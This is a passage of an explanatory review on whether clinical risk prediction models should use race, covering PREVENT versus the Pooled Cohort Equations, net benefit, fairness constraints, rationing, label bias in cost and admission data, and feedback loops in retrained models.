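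The March 2026 guideline dealt with this by lowering the thresholds when it adopted PREVENT. A physician writing in Undark, in *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), says PREVENT went from the exception to the rule that month. Murphy, Hershey and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification*, tested PREVENT with the lower thresholds on 6,098 people from the cohort in which McClelland and colleagues had studied arterial age. They were 45 to 84 when they joined, 27% were Black, 22% Hispanic and 12% Chinese American, and 366 had a heart attack or stroke over about ten years. The table compares the people each system would advise to take a statin.

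| | Pooled Cohort Equations, 2013 thresholds | PREVENT, 2026 thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Advised to take a statin | 3,364 (55%) | 3,073 (50%) |
| Of these, had a heart attack or stroke | 313 | 300 |
| Of these, had neither | 3,051 | 2,773 |

Under PREVENT, 506 people would have lost the drug recommendation and 215 would have gained it. Of those who lost it, 4.9% had a heart attack or stroke, compared with 5.6% of those who gained it. On balance, PREVENT would have missed 13 more people who had a heart attack or stroke and spared 278 others a drug they turned out not to need, about 21 for each additional person missed. The people who lost the recommendation and those who gained it had nearly the same risk, so the switch did little harm or good in this cohort.

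The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT ranked people by risk almost equally well, with C-statistics of 0.730 and 0.727, but PREVENT was better calibrated. In every risk category, the older equations predicted 1.6 to 2 times as many events as occurred, while PREVENT's predictions were much closer. Under PREVENT, statins would have been recommended for 50% of the cohort with the optional inputs and 54% without them, so the advice for a patient near the threshold can depend on whether the doctor enters those inputs.

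PREVENT's lower estimates can still mislead people deciding whether to start a statin, who need to know their risk without one. Many people in PREVENT's data began taking statins during follow-up, which prevented some of the heart attacks that the model would otherwise have counted. *PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* divided a large American cohort by whether patients had taken statins. Among those who had not, PREVENT underestimated the risk, while the Pooled Cohort Equations came close except in the highest tenth. People who never take statins differ in other ways from those who do, so this is an imperfect measure of untreated risk, but the objection is serious because PREVENT's main purpose is to guide the decision to start a statin.

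The old equations seem to underestimate risk in people with HIV, especially Black people and women. *Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* found that PREVENT's estimates for people with HIV are even lower. The study had no data on later heart attacks, so it couldn't measure the error, but lower estimates would almost certainly make the underestimation worse.

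### Neighborhood in place of race

If race stands in for living conditions, a model could use the conditions themselves. PREVENT does this modestly with its deprivation score. *Improving breast cancer risk assessment with neighborhood indicators using a case-control study* goes further, using a national database to compare 11,617 women who had breast cancer with 34,810 who did not. One model used age, earlier biopsies, family history, race and ethnicity. Another replaced race and ethnicity with a deprivation index for the woman's ZIP code and her survey answers about how orderly, friendly and walkable her neighborhood was. A third used all of these predictors.

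All three ranked women about equally poorly, partly because the researchers matched each woman with cancer to women of nearly the same age, which removes most of what age contributes. The fifth of women with the highest predicted risk included 27% to 36% of the cancers when the model used race, and 28% to 37% when it used neighborhoods. Replacing race with neighborhoods didn't reduce accuracy on these measures, but accuracy was low to begin with.

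The calibration results were less reassuring. The researchers calculated an average calibration error for each racial group, with 0 meaning perfect calibration. Among women whose diagnosis came after they joined the database, replacing race with neighborhood lowered the error for Hispanic women from 0.29 to 0.12 but raised it for Black women from 0.16 to 0.24. Among women who had reported their cancer only in a survey, the error rose from 0.31 to 0.70 for Black women and from 0.49 to 0.85 for Hispanic women. In three of the four groups with earlier diagnoses, the error for Black women fell.

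Neighborhood data are also a weak stand-in for race. Race and ethnicity accounted for 12% of the variation in the deprivation index and at most 4% of the variation in the survey answers. That could be an advantage, since the indicators might carry information that race does not. But two-thirds of the women had not answered the neighborhood surveys. The researchers estimated the missing answers from each woman's other data, including her race, her ethnicity and whether she had cancer, so for most women the model without race used survey scores that were partly based on race. When the researchers repeated the analysis with only the women who had answered, the overall AUCs were similar, but some racial groups had too few women for stable results.

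## Do more accurate predictions lead to better decisions, and for every group?

A better risk estimate helps a patient only if it changes what the doctor does. If adding race to a model raises a man's estimated ten-year risk of a heart attack from 15% to 18%, he gets the same advice about statins. Researchers therefore measure the value of decisions based on a model separately from the model's accuracy, usually as net benefit.

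Net benefit gives one point for every ill patient who receives an intervention and subtracts t points for every patient, ill or well, who receives it, where t is the decision threshold. UTICalc's threshold for taking urine by catheter is 2%, so each procedure subtracts 0.02 points. Among 1,000 feverish children, 70 of them infected, using the calculator means catheterizing about 66 infected and 605 uninfected children, which scores 66 − 0.02 × 671 = 53 points. Catheterizing every child scores 70 − 0.02 × 1,000 = 50, and catheterizing none scores 0. Using the calculator instead of catheterizing every child is therefore worth about as much as finding three more infections per 1,000 children with no additional catheterizations.

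For a single patient with risk r, the expected gain from the intervention is r − t, which is zero at the threshold.

### The argument for using every predictor

Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023), in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, argue that patients of all races are better off when doctors base decisions on race together with everything else they know about the patient. They judge decisions by total health benefit, which is a utilitarian standard. Whether that standard is morally right is a separate question. Their framework treats race like any other predictor, which should inform the decision if it changes the probability of illness.

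The reasoning is that a doctor who knows the risk for a patient's own group can still make the choice that the average risk would have suggested, and a doctor who uses the information well will depart from it only for something better. This holds within each group, so no group loses. In the earlier example, groups A and B have 1,000 people each and risks of 4% and 8%, and a model that omits group gives everyone 6%. At a threshold of 7.5%, doctors treat group B only if the model includes group, which gains 5 points (80 − 75) for group B and changes nothing for group A. At a threshold of 5%, group A would gain instead, because including group would stop doctors from treating its members at a net loss of 10 points (40 − 50), while group B would be treated either way.

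The argument depends on accurate risk estimates. Suppose that doctors diagnose the disease too readily in group B and that the group's true risk is 6%. Treating all 1,000 people then scores 60 − 75 = −15, so the more detailed model does harm. The threshold must also be right. If treatment is worthwhile only above a 10% risk, treating group B at a true risk of 8% scores 80 − 100 = −20, and the cruder model gives a better result by accident. Finally, the decision-maker must be acting in the patient's interest. An insurer trying to save money or a hospital rationing scarce resources could use the same estimate to the patient's disadvantage.

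Manski and colleagues extend the argument to a two-period setting, in which society can also act on the causes of the disease, and reach the same conclusion. According to The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, Manski and Mullahy see the need to use race as temporary, because better measurements of what race stands for, such as exposure to pollution, could replace it.

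### How many decisions change

Even if no group loses, the gain may be small. In *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues estimated it for three decisions. They applied established race-aware models to a national health survey for heart disease and breast cancer, and to data from a large lung screening trial, assuming that the models' estimates were correct. For a race-blind comparison, they averaged each person's estimate over the racial groups, giving more weight to groups more common among people who matched on the models' other inputs.

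| Decision | Threshold | Same decision with and without race | Gain from race, per 10,000 people | Gain per changed decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statin to prevent heart disease | 7.5% | 98% | 2.0 | 0.010 |
| Drug to prevent breast cancer | 1.67% | 97% | 0.49 | 0.0016 |
| CT scan for lung cancer | 2% | 95% | 1.76 | 0.0035 |

The averaged estimates were badly miscalibrated: too low for Black people for heart disease and lung cancer, and too high for Asian people for breast and lung cancer. Even so, the gains from including race were small. In the heart disease row, 2% of people get a different decision, or 200 in every 10,000, and the total gain is 2 points, so each changed decision gains about 0.01 on average. The gain from correcting a decision is the distance between the patient's risk and the threshold, so the average person whose decision changed had a risk about one percentage point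 away from 7.5%. Including race moves nearly everyone's estimate, but it changes the advice only for people near the threshold, who benefit least from the right advice.

Without race, the heart disease model was worth 388 points per 10,000 compared with treating nobody, and adding race raised that by about 2 points, or 0.5%. Race added about 1% for lung screening and 4% for breast cancer. In their review of disputed algorithms, Coots and colleagues found the same pattern for diabetes screening, where race added 0.2% and 94% of people got the same recommendation with or without it. Two points per 10,000 can still matter in a large population. Across 50 million adults, that gain would be worth as much as treating 10,000 more people who are heading for a heart attack or stroke, without treating anyone unnecessarily.

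Some of the assumptions favor the race-aware models. The analysis treats their estimates as correct, so it counts no harm from their errors. A race-unaware model built from scratch could also add inputs such as neighborhood, which would probably narrow the difference. Other assumptions understate the benefit of including race. The analysis gives each decision a single threshold, while many guidelines have several, and including race could change the advice at each one. The gain would also be larger if some groups benefit more from treatment than others. The breast cancer result rests on the weakest data, because the survey did not record family history and the researchers filled it in at random from national rates.

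The gains also differed between groups. Black people gained most for heart disease, Asian people for breast cancer and Hispanic people for lung cancer, though Coots and colleagues found that no group gained more than 17 points per 10,000. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024) found a more uneven result for diabetes in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*. They built models on data from 477,558 British volunteers aged 40 to 70 and assumed that doctors would refer anyone with a five-year risk above 15% to a lifestyle program that prevents 58% of cases.

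They also changed the measure. Under ordinary net benefit, treating nobody scores 0 in every group, even if one group has far more disease. Their version starts from the number of people who would stay well without treatment and adds the benefit of the model's decisions, so a group with no diabetes would score 10,000.

| Group | Score if doctors refer nobody | Score with a model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
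|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

Including ethnicity raised the gain for Asian participants from 23 to 55 per 10,000. But only 2.1% of the volunteers were Asian, so the increase averages 0.7 per 10,000 across the whole cohort, similar to the averages that Coots and colleagues reported. Changes in decisions can also be concentrated in one group. In the breast cancer study by Kerlikowske and colleagues, including race moved about a third of all Black women into a higher risk category.

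### Why scarcity raises the stakes

When a hospital is short of a treatment, the cutoff depends on the supply and can be far above the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. Coots and colleagues imagined that only people with a ten-year heart disease risk above 12%, the riskiest quarter, could get statins. Adding race to the model then gained Black patients about 80 points per 10,000, on top of the 533 from the race-unaware model.

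Treatment is still worthwhile from a risk of 7.5%, so an untreated patient with a risk of 12% loses 0.045 points, more than four times the average stake in the table above. More people also get a different decision. If each changed decision is worth about 0.05 points, a gain of 80 points per 10,000 Black patients implies that roughly 1,600 of them get a different decision. The calculation only approximates a fixed supply, because it holds the cutoff constant rather than the number of treatments. The gain also depends on the disease, since race added little for the breast cancer drugs even under scarcity.

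The argument that every group gains fails when treatment is rationed. Suppose that 1,000 people in group A have a risk of 10%, 1,000 in group B have a risk of 14%, and there are 1,000 courses of a treatment that is worthwhile above 7.5%. Count the gain from each course as the patient's risk minus 7.5%. A model that omits group predicts 12% for everyone, so a lottery would give each group about 500 courses. Group A would gain 500 × 0.025 = 12.5 and group B would gain 500 × 0.065 = 32.5, for a total of 45. If the model includes group, all the courses go to group B and the total rises to 65, but group A gets nothing, although its members would have benefited. In the statin example, using race likewise gives lower-risk White, Hispanic and Asian patients lower priority.

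In the United States, the groups at higher risk are often those already in worse health, so rationing care by more accurate predictions can narrow a disparity. Ladin and colleagues give the example of a lifestyle program for the quarter of prediabetic patients at highest risk of diabetes, in a sample of 1.1 million. They report that Black patients would make up 31% of those chosen by a race-unaware model and 51% of those chosen by a race-aware one. The figures more plausibly describe the share of Black patients whom the program would reach, though the increase is large on either reading. If Black patients were half of the quarter chosen, they would be an eighth of all patients, which is about the whole Black share of the American population.

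Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues studied lung cancer screening with only enough scans for 3% of people, setting separate risk thresholds for the most deprived fifth of the population and for everyone else. Among the best available combinations of thresholds, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 points per 10,000, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. A health service could therefore direct more scans to poor areas and lose very little health overall, because the scans would move between people with similar risks.

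### What equal screening rates would cost

Many fairness proposals aim for equal rates of screening or of missed cases across groups. Coots and colleagues worked out what this would mean for lung cancer. They used the Lung Cancer Risk Assessment Tool, a race-aware model, to estimate risk for participants in the same trial, which had enrolled people at high risk. The recommended screening threshold is a 2% risk. The rate of missed cases is the share of people with lung cancer whose estimated risk is below the threshold.

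| Group | Share above 2% | Threshold that gives every group a 62% screening rate | Missed cancers at 2% | Threshold that gives every group about 15% missed cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 62% | 2.0% | 13% | 2.1% |
| Black | 74% | 2.6% | 10% | 2.3% |
| Asian | 35% | 1.2% | 28% | 1.3% |
| Hispanic | 36% | 1.2% | 44% | 1.1% |

If screening rates were equal across groups, a Black smoker with a 2.5% risk would miss a scan likely to help, and a Hispanic smoker with a 1.3% risk would get one likely to do more harm than good, for example by leading to needless biopsies. Equalizing missed cancers has similar effects, though the change for Black people is smaller. Coots and colleagues conclude that such policies can harm members of every group they are meant to protect.

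A rough calculation suggests that equal screening rates would do modest harm. They would deny scans to 12% of the Black participants, all with risks between 2.0% and 2.6%. If those risks are spread evenly, the average loss is 0.003 points for each person denied a scan, or about 4 points per 10,000 Black participants. Among Hispanic participants, 26% would get an extra scan at an average loss of 0.004 points each, or about 10 points per 10,000 participants. Both these losses and the gains from including race are small because the people affected are close to the threshold. Anyone who thinks a gain of a few points per 10,000 is too small to justify using race in a model can't also treat a similar loss as a decisive objection to equal rates.

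The stronger reply is that the risk estimates may be biased. If the tool underestimates Hispanic people's risk by 40%, a Hispanic person with an estimate of 1.2% has an actual risk of 2.0%, and a threshold of 1.2% for this group corrects the error. Checking calibration within each group would settle this, but about 90% of the trial's participants were White, so there were few cancers in the other groups to check against.

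A gap between groups in missed cases can also come from a poor selection rule. The U.S. Preventive Services Task Force recommends yearly scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for 20 years and still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. Studies found that this rule misses a larger share of lung cancers in Black people than in White people. Under the 2% risk threshold, the share of cancers missed is lowest among Black people, so much of the gap probably came from selecting people by age and smoking alone.

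Sensitivity can also differ between groups when nothing is wrong with the model. Ladin and colleagues simulated two million patients in two groups, with average risks of 7.1% and 13.0%, and tested the same formula they had used to generate the illnesses. It was perfectly calibrated in both groups and had an AUC of 0.68 in each. With a 10% risk threshold, it caught 42% of cases in the low-risk group and 78% in the high-risk group. A model catches a larger share of a group's cases when more of the group has risks well above the threshold.

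### Training a model to treat groups equally

Group-specific thresholds don't change the risk estimates, but developers can change the estimates themselves by adding a penalty during training that grows with the difference between groups. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020), in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*, tested such penalties on three American databases covering about 199,000 hospital patients at Stanford, 8 million insured patients and 26,000 intensive care patients. Their neural networks predicted outcomes such as death in hospital, a long stay or readmission within 30 days. For 25 combinations of database, outcome and attribute (age, sex, or race and ethnicity), they trained models with penalties of ten strengths.

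With few exceptions, penalties for unequal error rates made the models worse for every group, and stronger penalties caused larger losses. Calibration within groups generally got worse too. Penalties that pushed the groups' predictions together regardless of outcome had more varied effects. In the Stanford readmission model, one such penalty raised the AUC for Black patients from 0.66 to 0.69. Some gaps did not shrink at all, and a strong penalty meant to equalize predictions for men and women who were later readmitted moved those predictions further apart.

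Stanford HAI's *Promoting Algorithmic Fairness in Clinical Risk Prediction* (2022), a policy brief on this study, says that no technical solution to unfairness avoids a loss of accuracy. That is too strong, given the improvement for Black patients. Pfohl and colleagues also caution that a different training method, which limits the gap instead of penalizing it, might lose less accuracy. Their study measured the accuracy of predictions, not the value of decisions, which Pfohl examined in later work. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a review, reports that a 2022 study by Pfohl and coauthors found that building fairness into training typically did not increase net benefit. They advised training an ordinary model and adjusting the thresholds afterward.

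A policy can also narrow the gap between groups by making both worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues evaluated one that sent a random 5% of people to the diabetes program. It reduced the gap between White and Asian participants by 25 points per 10,000, but left both groups with lower scores than if nobody had gone.

Sometimes a smaller gap in errors makes no measurable difference to patients. Anderson and colleagues found that removing race from UTICalc brought its sensitivities for Black children and other children closer together. They then used a decision tree to model each child's care, from the catheter to antibiotics to possible resistance, and assigned each outcome a value between 0 and 1. The average was 0.9504 with the old version and 0.9499 with the new one, even though the new version changed which children qualified for a catheter. Of 112 Black children, 27 newly qualified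 and 7 no longer did. Of 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

The values came from what insurers or families might pay, so a child's pain counted only if it cost money. Anderson and colleagues conclude that outcomes did not become more equal, but their figures only partly support this. The gap in average value between the groups fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068. They attribute the drop to chance (p = 0.44), but it is about three times its reported standard deviation of 0.0027, which is hard to reconcile with that p-value.

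### When a group attribute makes predictions worse for a group

The claim that every group gains applies to true risks, which a fitted model only approximates. *When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) proposes two tests for any model that uses group attributes. Each group should get predictions at least as accurate as those from a model without the attributes. Each group should also get predictions at least as accurate when its members report their own group as when they report another. If a model fails either test, some people give personal information and get worse predictions than they would have without giving it or by reporting another group.

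They show how this can happen with an invented example of 101 patients, in which age and sex determine who is ill.

| Group | Ill | Well | Errors without age and sex | Errors with age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |

Without age and sex, the model can only give everyone the same answer, and answering "well" is wrong for 50 people. With one term for being young and another for being female, it correctly flags young men and older women as ill. But young women get both terms, so they have the highest score, although none of them is ill. Total errors fall from 50 to 24, and all 24 are young women wrongly flagged as ill. A separate term for each combination of age and sex would fix this.

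The harm is harder to establish in real data. The researchers trained a model to detect sleep apnea, a disorder in which breathing stops during sleep, on data from 1,152 patients. Adding age and sex lowered the overall error rate from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised it from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Those groups had 123 and 49 members, so the increases amount to about three more errors among the women and one more among the men.

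In four of six clinical datasets, the standard approach of adding one term per attribute significantly raised the error rate for at least one group. AUC and calibration each worsened significantly for at least one group in five datasets. The researchers used a 10% significance level, so with four to six groups per dataset, chance alone would produce at least one such result 34% to 47% of the time unless they corrected for the number of tests. The findings are good evidence that developers should check each group, but weaker evidence of how often adding these terms harms one.

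The paper's most detailed case is a model that uses race to predict death among 2,066 intensive care patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race lowered the overall error rate by 1.4 percentage points, but raised it by 2.7 points for Black men and 1.9 points for men classed as neither Black nor White. The error rate for this last group would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. The individual figures are uncertain because the test set held only about 400 patients and the range of changes in the paper's text does not match its table.

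Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using whichever model works best for each group, whether it omits the attributes, includes them, or is trained on that group alone. For Black women in the kidney data, a separate model cut the 55.5% error rate by 33 percentage points. But choosing the best of three models on a small test set makes the chosen model look better than it is. Separate models also need enough patients, and Khor and colleagues had too few Asian patients to train one in their colorectal cancer study.

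None of this contradicts Manski and colleagues, because the harm comes from risk estimates that are wrong for a group, and their argument excludes that case. So a developer can't cite their argument as a reason to skip the check.

### Separate advice for separate decisions

Paulus and Kent trace much of the reluctance to use race in medical predictions to settings such as bail and lending, where a score always counts for or against a person. The same is true when care is rationed, but not when patients and clinicians make a shared decision. Ladin and colleagues convened the GUIDE panel, which based its recommendations on this distinction. Its 14 experts, from fields including medicine, statistics, law and ethics, met five times in 2020 and 2021 and kept only items that at least 75% of them supported.

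For shared decisions, the panel prioritizes accuracy. It accepts race as an input only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information a clinic can obtain, and large enough to change the decision for some patients. The last condition is easy to meet. In the analysis by Coots and colleagues, race met it by changing the statin decision for 2% of people, although the gain was 2 points per 10,000. The panel does not say how large a benefit must be to outweigh the objections to using race. It acknowledges that a race-unaware model may often be preferable for shared decisions, even when less accurate, because the clinical gains from race can be modest. When a model does use race, the panel wants clinicians to tell patients.

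When a model is used to ration a resource, the panel says the decision to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities, and the model should neither worsen nor ignore existing ones. Developers should estimate how the model would divide the resource among racial groups, and health systems should keep checking this once they use it. Where principles of fairness conflict, the panel recommends consulting the people affected, making the rules public and allowing appeals.

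The two sets of advice can conflict when one number is used for both purposes, as eGFR is for drug dosing and transplant listing. Coots and colleagues accept that policymakers may want some parity in who receives kidneys, even if that sometimes puts a healthier Black patient ahead of a sicker White one. They object to pursuing parity through an equation that underestimates Black patients' kidney function. A health system that agreed would choose drug doses with the most accurate estimate available and write any preference about who gets a kidney into the allocation rules, where patients could see and challenge it.

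## Can a demographic attribute teach a model past inequity?

A demographic attribute can teach a model past inequity if the label records what the health system did rather than how ill people were. A model trained on such a label reproduces any unequal treatment in the records, and including race can make it do so more closely. Researchers call this label bias. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) defines it as a systematic mismatch, differing between groups, between the recorded outcome and the thing it should measure. Random recording errors that affect everyone equally don't count.

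Suppose an emergency department sees 1,000 patients from each of two equally ill groups, A and B. In each group, 500 patients look severely ill on arrival, and 300 of them need a hospital bed. The other 500 look mildly ill, and 100 of them need one. Doctors admit every group A patient who needs a bed, but only three-quarters of the group B patients who do. Developers then train two models on the admission records, one with group as an input and one without.

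| Patients | Need a bed | Admitted | Prediction without group | Prediction with group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, severe | 60% | 60% | 52.5% | 60% |
| Group B, severe | 60% | 45% | 52.5% | 45% |
| Group A, mild | 20% | 20% | 17.5% | 20% |
| Group B, mild | 20% | 15% | 17.5% | 15% |

A developer who had only the admission records would choose the model with group, because its AUC on those records is 0.72, compared with 0.69 for the model without group. When judged by need, the two models rank patients equally well (AUC 0.71), but including group doubles the average squared error of the predicted risks. With a decision threshold of 50%, the model without group misses 100 of the 400 patients in group B who need a bed, and the model with group misses all 400.

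### Emergency admissions in Boston

The same problem arises with real admission records. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, the source of the AUCs of 0.838 and 0.839 cited earlier, used 376,211 emergency visits to Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2011 and 2019. Licoppe and colleagues trained neural networks with and without race as an input, using information available on arrival, such as age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and a nurse's rating of urgency. They gave both versions the same starting weights and batches of data, and averaged the predictions over 50 runs, so that chance differences in training would not look like an effect of race.

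| Group | Admitted | Average change in predicted risk from adding race | Sensitivity without race | Sensitivity with race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 43.4% | +1.9 points | 0.647 | 0.654 |
| Asian | 31.1% | −1.2 points | 0.580 | 0.545 |
| Other | 30.4% | −1.0 points | 0.584 | 0.552 |
| Black | 28.6% | −3.1 points | 0.535 | 0.432 |
| Hispanic | 25.0% | −5.0 points | 0.489 | 0.389 |

Sensitivity here is measured against doctors' admission decisions, not against illness. Across the 25,073 visits by Black patients in the held-out data, adding race made the model miss about 735 more patients whom doctors admitted and flag about 774 fewer whom doctors sent home. Accuracy for these patients therefore rose from 78.6% to 78.8%. If the doctors were right every time, the two changes roughly cancel out. If some of the 774 needed admission, the model with race did worse than its accuracy suggests.

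In the first of two checks, the researchers copied records at random from the smaller groups until every group was as large as the White one, then retrained the models. Adding race still raised predictions for White patients by 3.2 points and lowered them for Black patients by 1.5 and Hispanic patients by 3.0, according to the paper's abstract. So the effect doesn't depend on White patients being the majority. But copying records leaves each group's admission rate unchanged, so this check can't remove bias in the labels.

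The second check was to shuffle the race labels before the trained model made its predictions. When patients were grouped by their real race, the average change for each group shrank to less than one point. This shows that the model was responding to the race label and not to an accident of training. A model that had learned a real difference in need would also pass both checks.

The paper calls the shifts for White, Black and Hispanic patients large because their absolute effect sizes (Cohen's d, the change divided by a standard deviation) are 1.00, 1.23 and 1.35, all above its threshold of 0.8. But a d of 1.23 for a shift of 3.1 points implies a standard deviation of only 2.5 points, and predicted risks must vary far more than that between patients in a model with an AUC of 0.84. The effect sizes show that the shifts are consistent, but not that they are large.

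The study can't show how much of the admission gap reflects need, because its only measure of need was the doctors' decisions. If the race-aware model's average predictions match the actual admission rates, the model without race predicts about 10 points of the 15-point gap between White and Black patients from inputs such as age and complaint, and race accounts for the other 5. Those 5 points could come from illness that the arrival record misses, since the models had no medical history or test results. Some patients may have declined admission, or come with minor problems because they had no family doctor. Doctors may also have underestimated how ill Black patients were, or admitted White patients who could have gone home. The other 10 points could partly reflect bias too, because a nurse assigns the urgency rating, which is one of the inputs.

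### Health spending as a stand-in for need

Leaving race out does not prevent label bias. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that health systems used to pick patients for programs with extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, drugs and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical costs the following year, on the reasoning that sicker people cost more.

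Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at one academic hospital. The algorithm predicted cost and was well calibrated for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital enrolled people automatically, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, although everyone in the study had insurance. The researchers suggest that transport, work and childcare kept some people from getting care, and that distrust and doctors' attitudes also contributed.

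Adding race to the algorithm would not have solved the problem. Black patients cost only 3% to 4% more than White patients with similar scores, so a race term would have raised their predicted costs only slightly. Changing the label made a much larger difference. The researchers trained three new models, all without race, and compared the 3% of patients that each one scored highest.

| Label | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
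|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used data on how ill patients turned out to be, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions. The 26.7% in the table is a better guide to what a new label can achieve.

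Doctors could also enroll patients with lower scores, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose at random among people with similar scores.

After the study, the algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from the manufacturer's own data and doesn't show what happened in hospitals that kept using the product.

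### Choosing inputs when the label is biased

Obermeyer and coauthors later wrote an *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* for organizations that use such algorithms. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, Manski (2021) quotes its advice to "focus on the target variable the algorithm is predicting" and not on the inputs. A model that predicts a biased stand-in for the right target will be biased whatever its inputs, but if the target is right, race may help to predict it. Manski uses this to argue that label bias is no reason to remove race from models in general.

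The advice is mostly sound, but the choice of inputs also affects how much of the bias reaches patients. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) compares two models trained to predict future costs, using data released by Obermeyer's team. One had 150 inputs covering demographics, past costs and current health, and the other had only the 128 health inputs. At every program size, the smaller model found more of the patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and enrolled more Black patients. Because it dropped demographics and past costs together, the comparison doesn't show which of them made the larger model perform worse. Past costs seem the likelier cause, since they directly reflect the spending gap.

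### Diagnoses, deaths and life-years as labels

Many models are trained to predict diagnoses, which depend on who sees a doctor. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict whether a doctor had ever told a person that they had diabetes, using age, race and BMI. It underestimated the true risk in every group, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. Including race did not help, because the model had learned how often each group gets a diagnosis. The survey that supplied the data gave everyone a blood test, which revealed the error. The researchers fixed it by counting a person as diabetic if either the test or a doctor had found the disease.

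The choice of which disease to predict can have a similar effect. The Framingham score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black Americans. Coots and colleagues count this as a risk of label bias, because doctors used the score to judge heart risk in general.

Death is harder to misrecord, but a model can still learn from an unrepresentative set of patients. The heart-failure score adds three points for anyone not recorded as Black because Black patients in its data died in hospital less often. Coots and colleagues offer a possible explanation. Having already seen a cardiologist is one of the strongest predictors of admission to a cardiology ward, and Black patients were less likely to have seen one. Those who were admitted may therefore have had unusually good care. If so, the score could underestimate the risk of Black patients at hospitals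 that treat mainly poor patients.

Predicting life-years raises a different problem, because an accurate prediction can still build in a disadvantage. Some lung cancer models estimate how much life a person would gain from screening, while others estimate the chance of cancer. Suppose a scan has a 0.5% chance of preventing a lung cancer death in each of two smokers, and a model that uses race expects one to live another 20 years and the other another 17. Their expected gains are about 37 and 31 days. If screening requires an expected gain of at least 34 days, only the first smoker gets a scan, although it is equally likely to save either of them.

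Black Americans live shorter lives on average, which researchers attribute to social conditions such as income and place of residence. If a model uses race to estimate how many life-years a patient would gain from care, those conditions can lower the estimate for Black patients and lead to them being offered less care. But Black smokers also have a higher risk of lung cancer, which raises the estimate, so including race could raise or lower it overall. Developers could avoid the problem by using the same life expectancy for people of every race while still counting a person's own illnesses, which affect how much they stand to gain. Few people would want to ignore age in the same way, since a much older person has fewer years to gain.

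### When a model's advice becomes its next training data

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, the predictions affect the outcomes that developers use to retrain it. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give an invented example involving ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to people with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After being retrained on these deaths, the model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients.

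The emergency department example can become such a loop. If doctors follow the model that includes group, with a threshold of 50%, they will send home every severely ill patient in group B, and the next model will learn that such patients have a 0% chance of admission. If doctors follow the model for half of these patients and decide as before for the rest, the recorded admission rate will fall from 45% to 22.5%.

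Loops can also run the other way. If a model warns that a patient is about to go into septic shock and doctors prevent it, the record shows a high-risk patient who stayed well. A model retrained on such records will underestimate the risk of people who need the same help. When researchers developed a new version of Scotland's emergency admission score, family doctors could already see scores from the previous version and may have acted on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* discusses this as a practical problem.

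There is very little evidence on how often feedback loops distort models in practice. Balcarcel and colleagues argue from hypothetical cases. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at a large healthcare organization and found that all four drifted from the performance they had shown in validation. Missing or late data was more strongly associated with the decline than changes in the patients were. But the study excluded retrained systems, the ones where a loop could feed back into the model.

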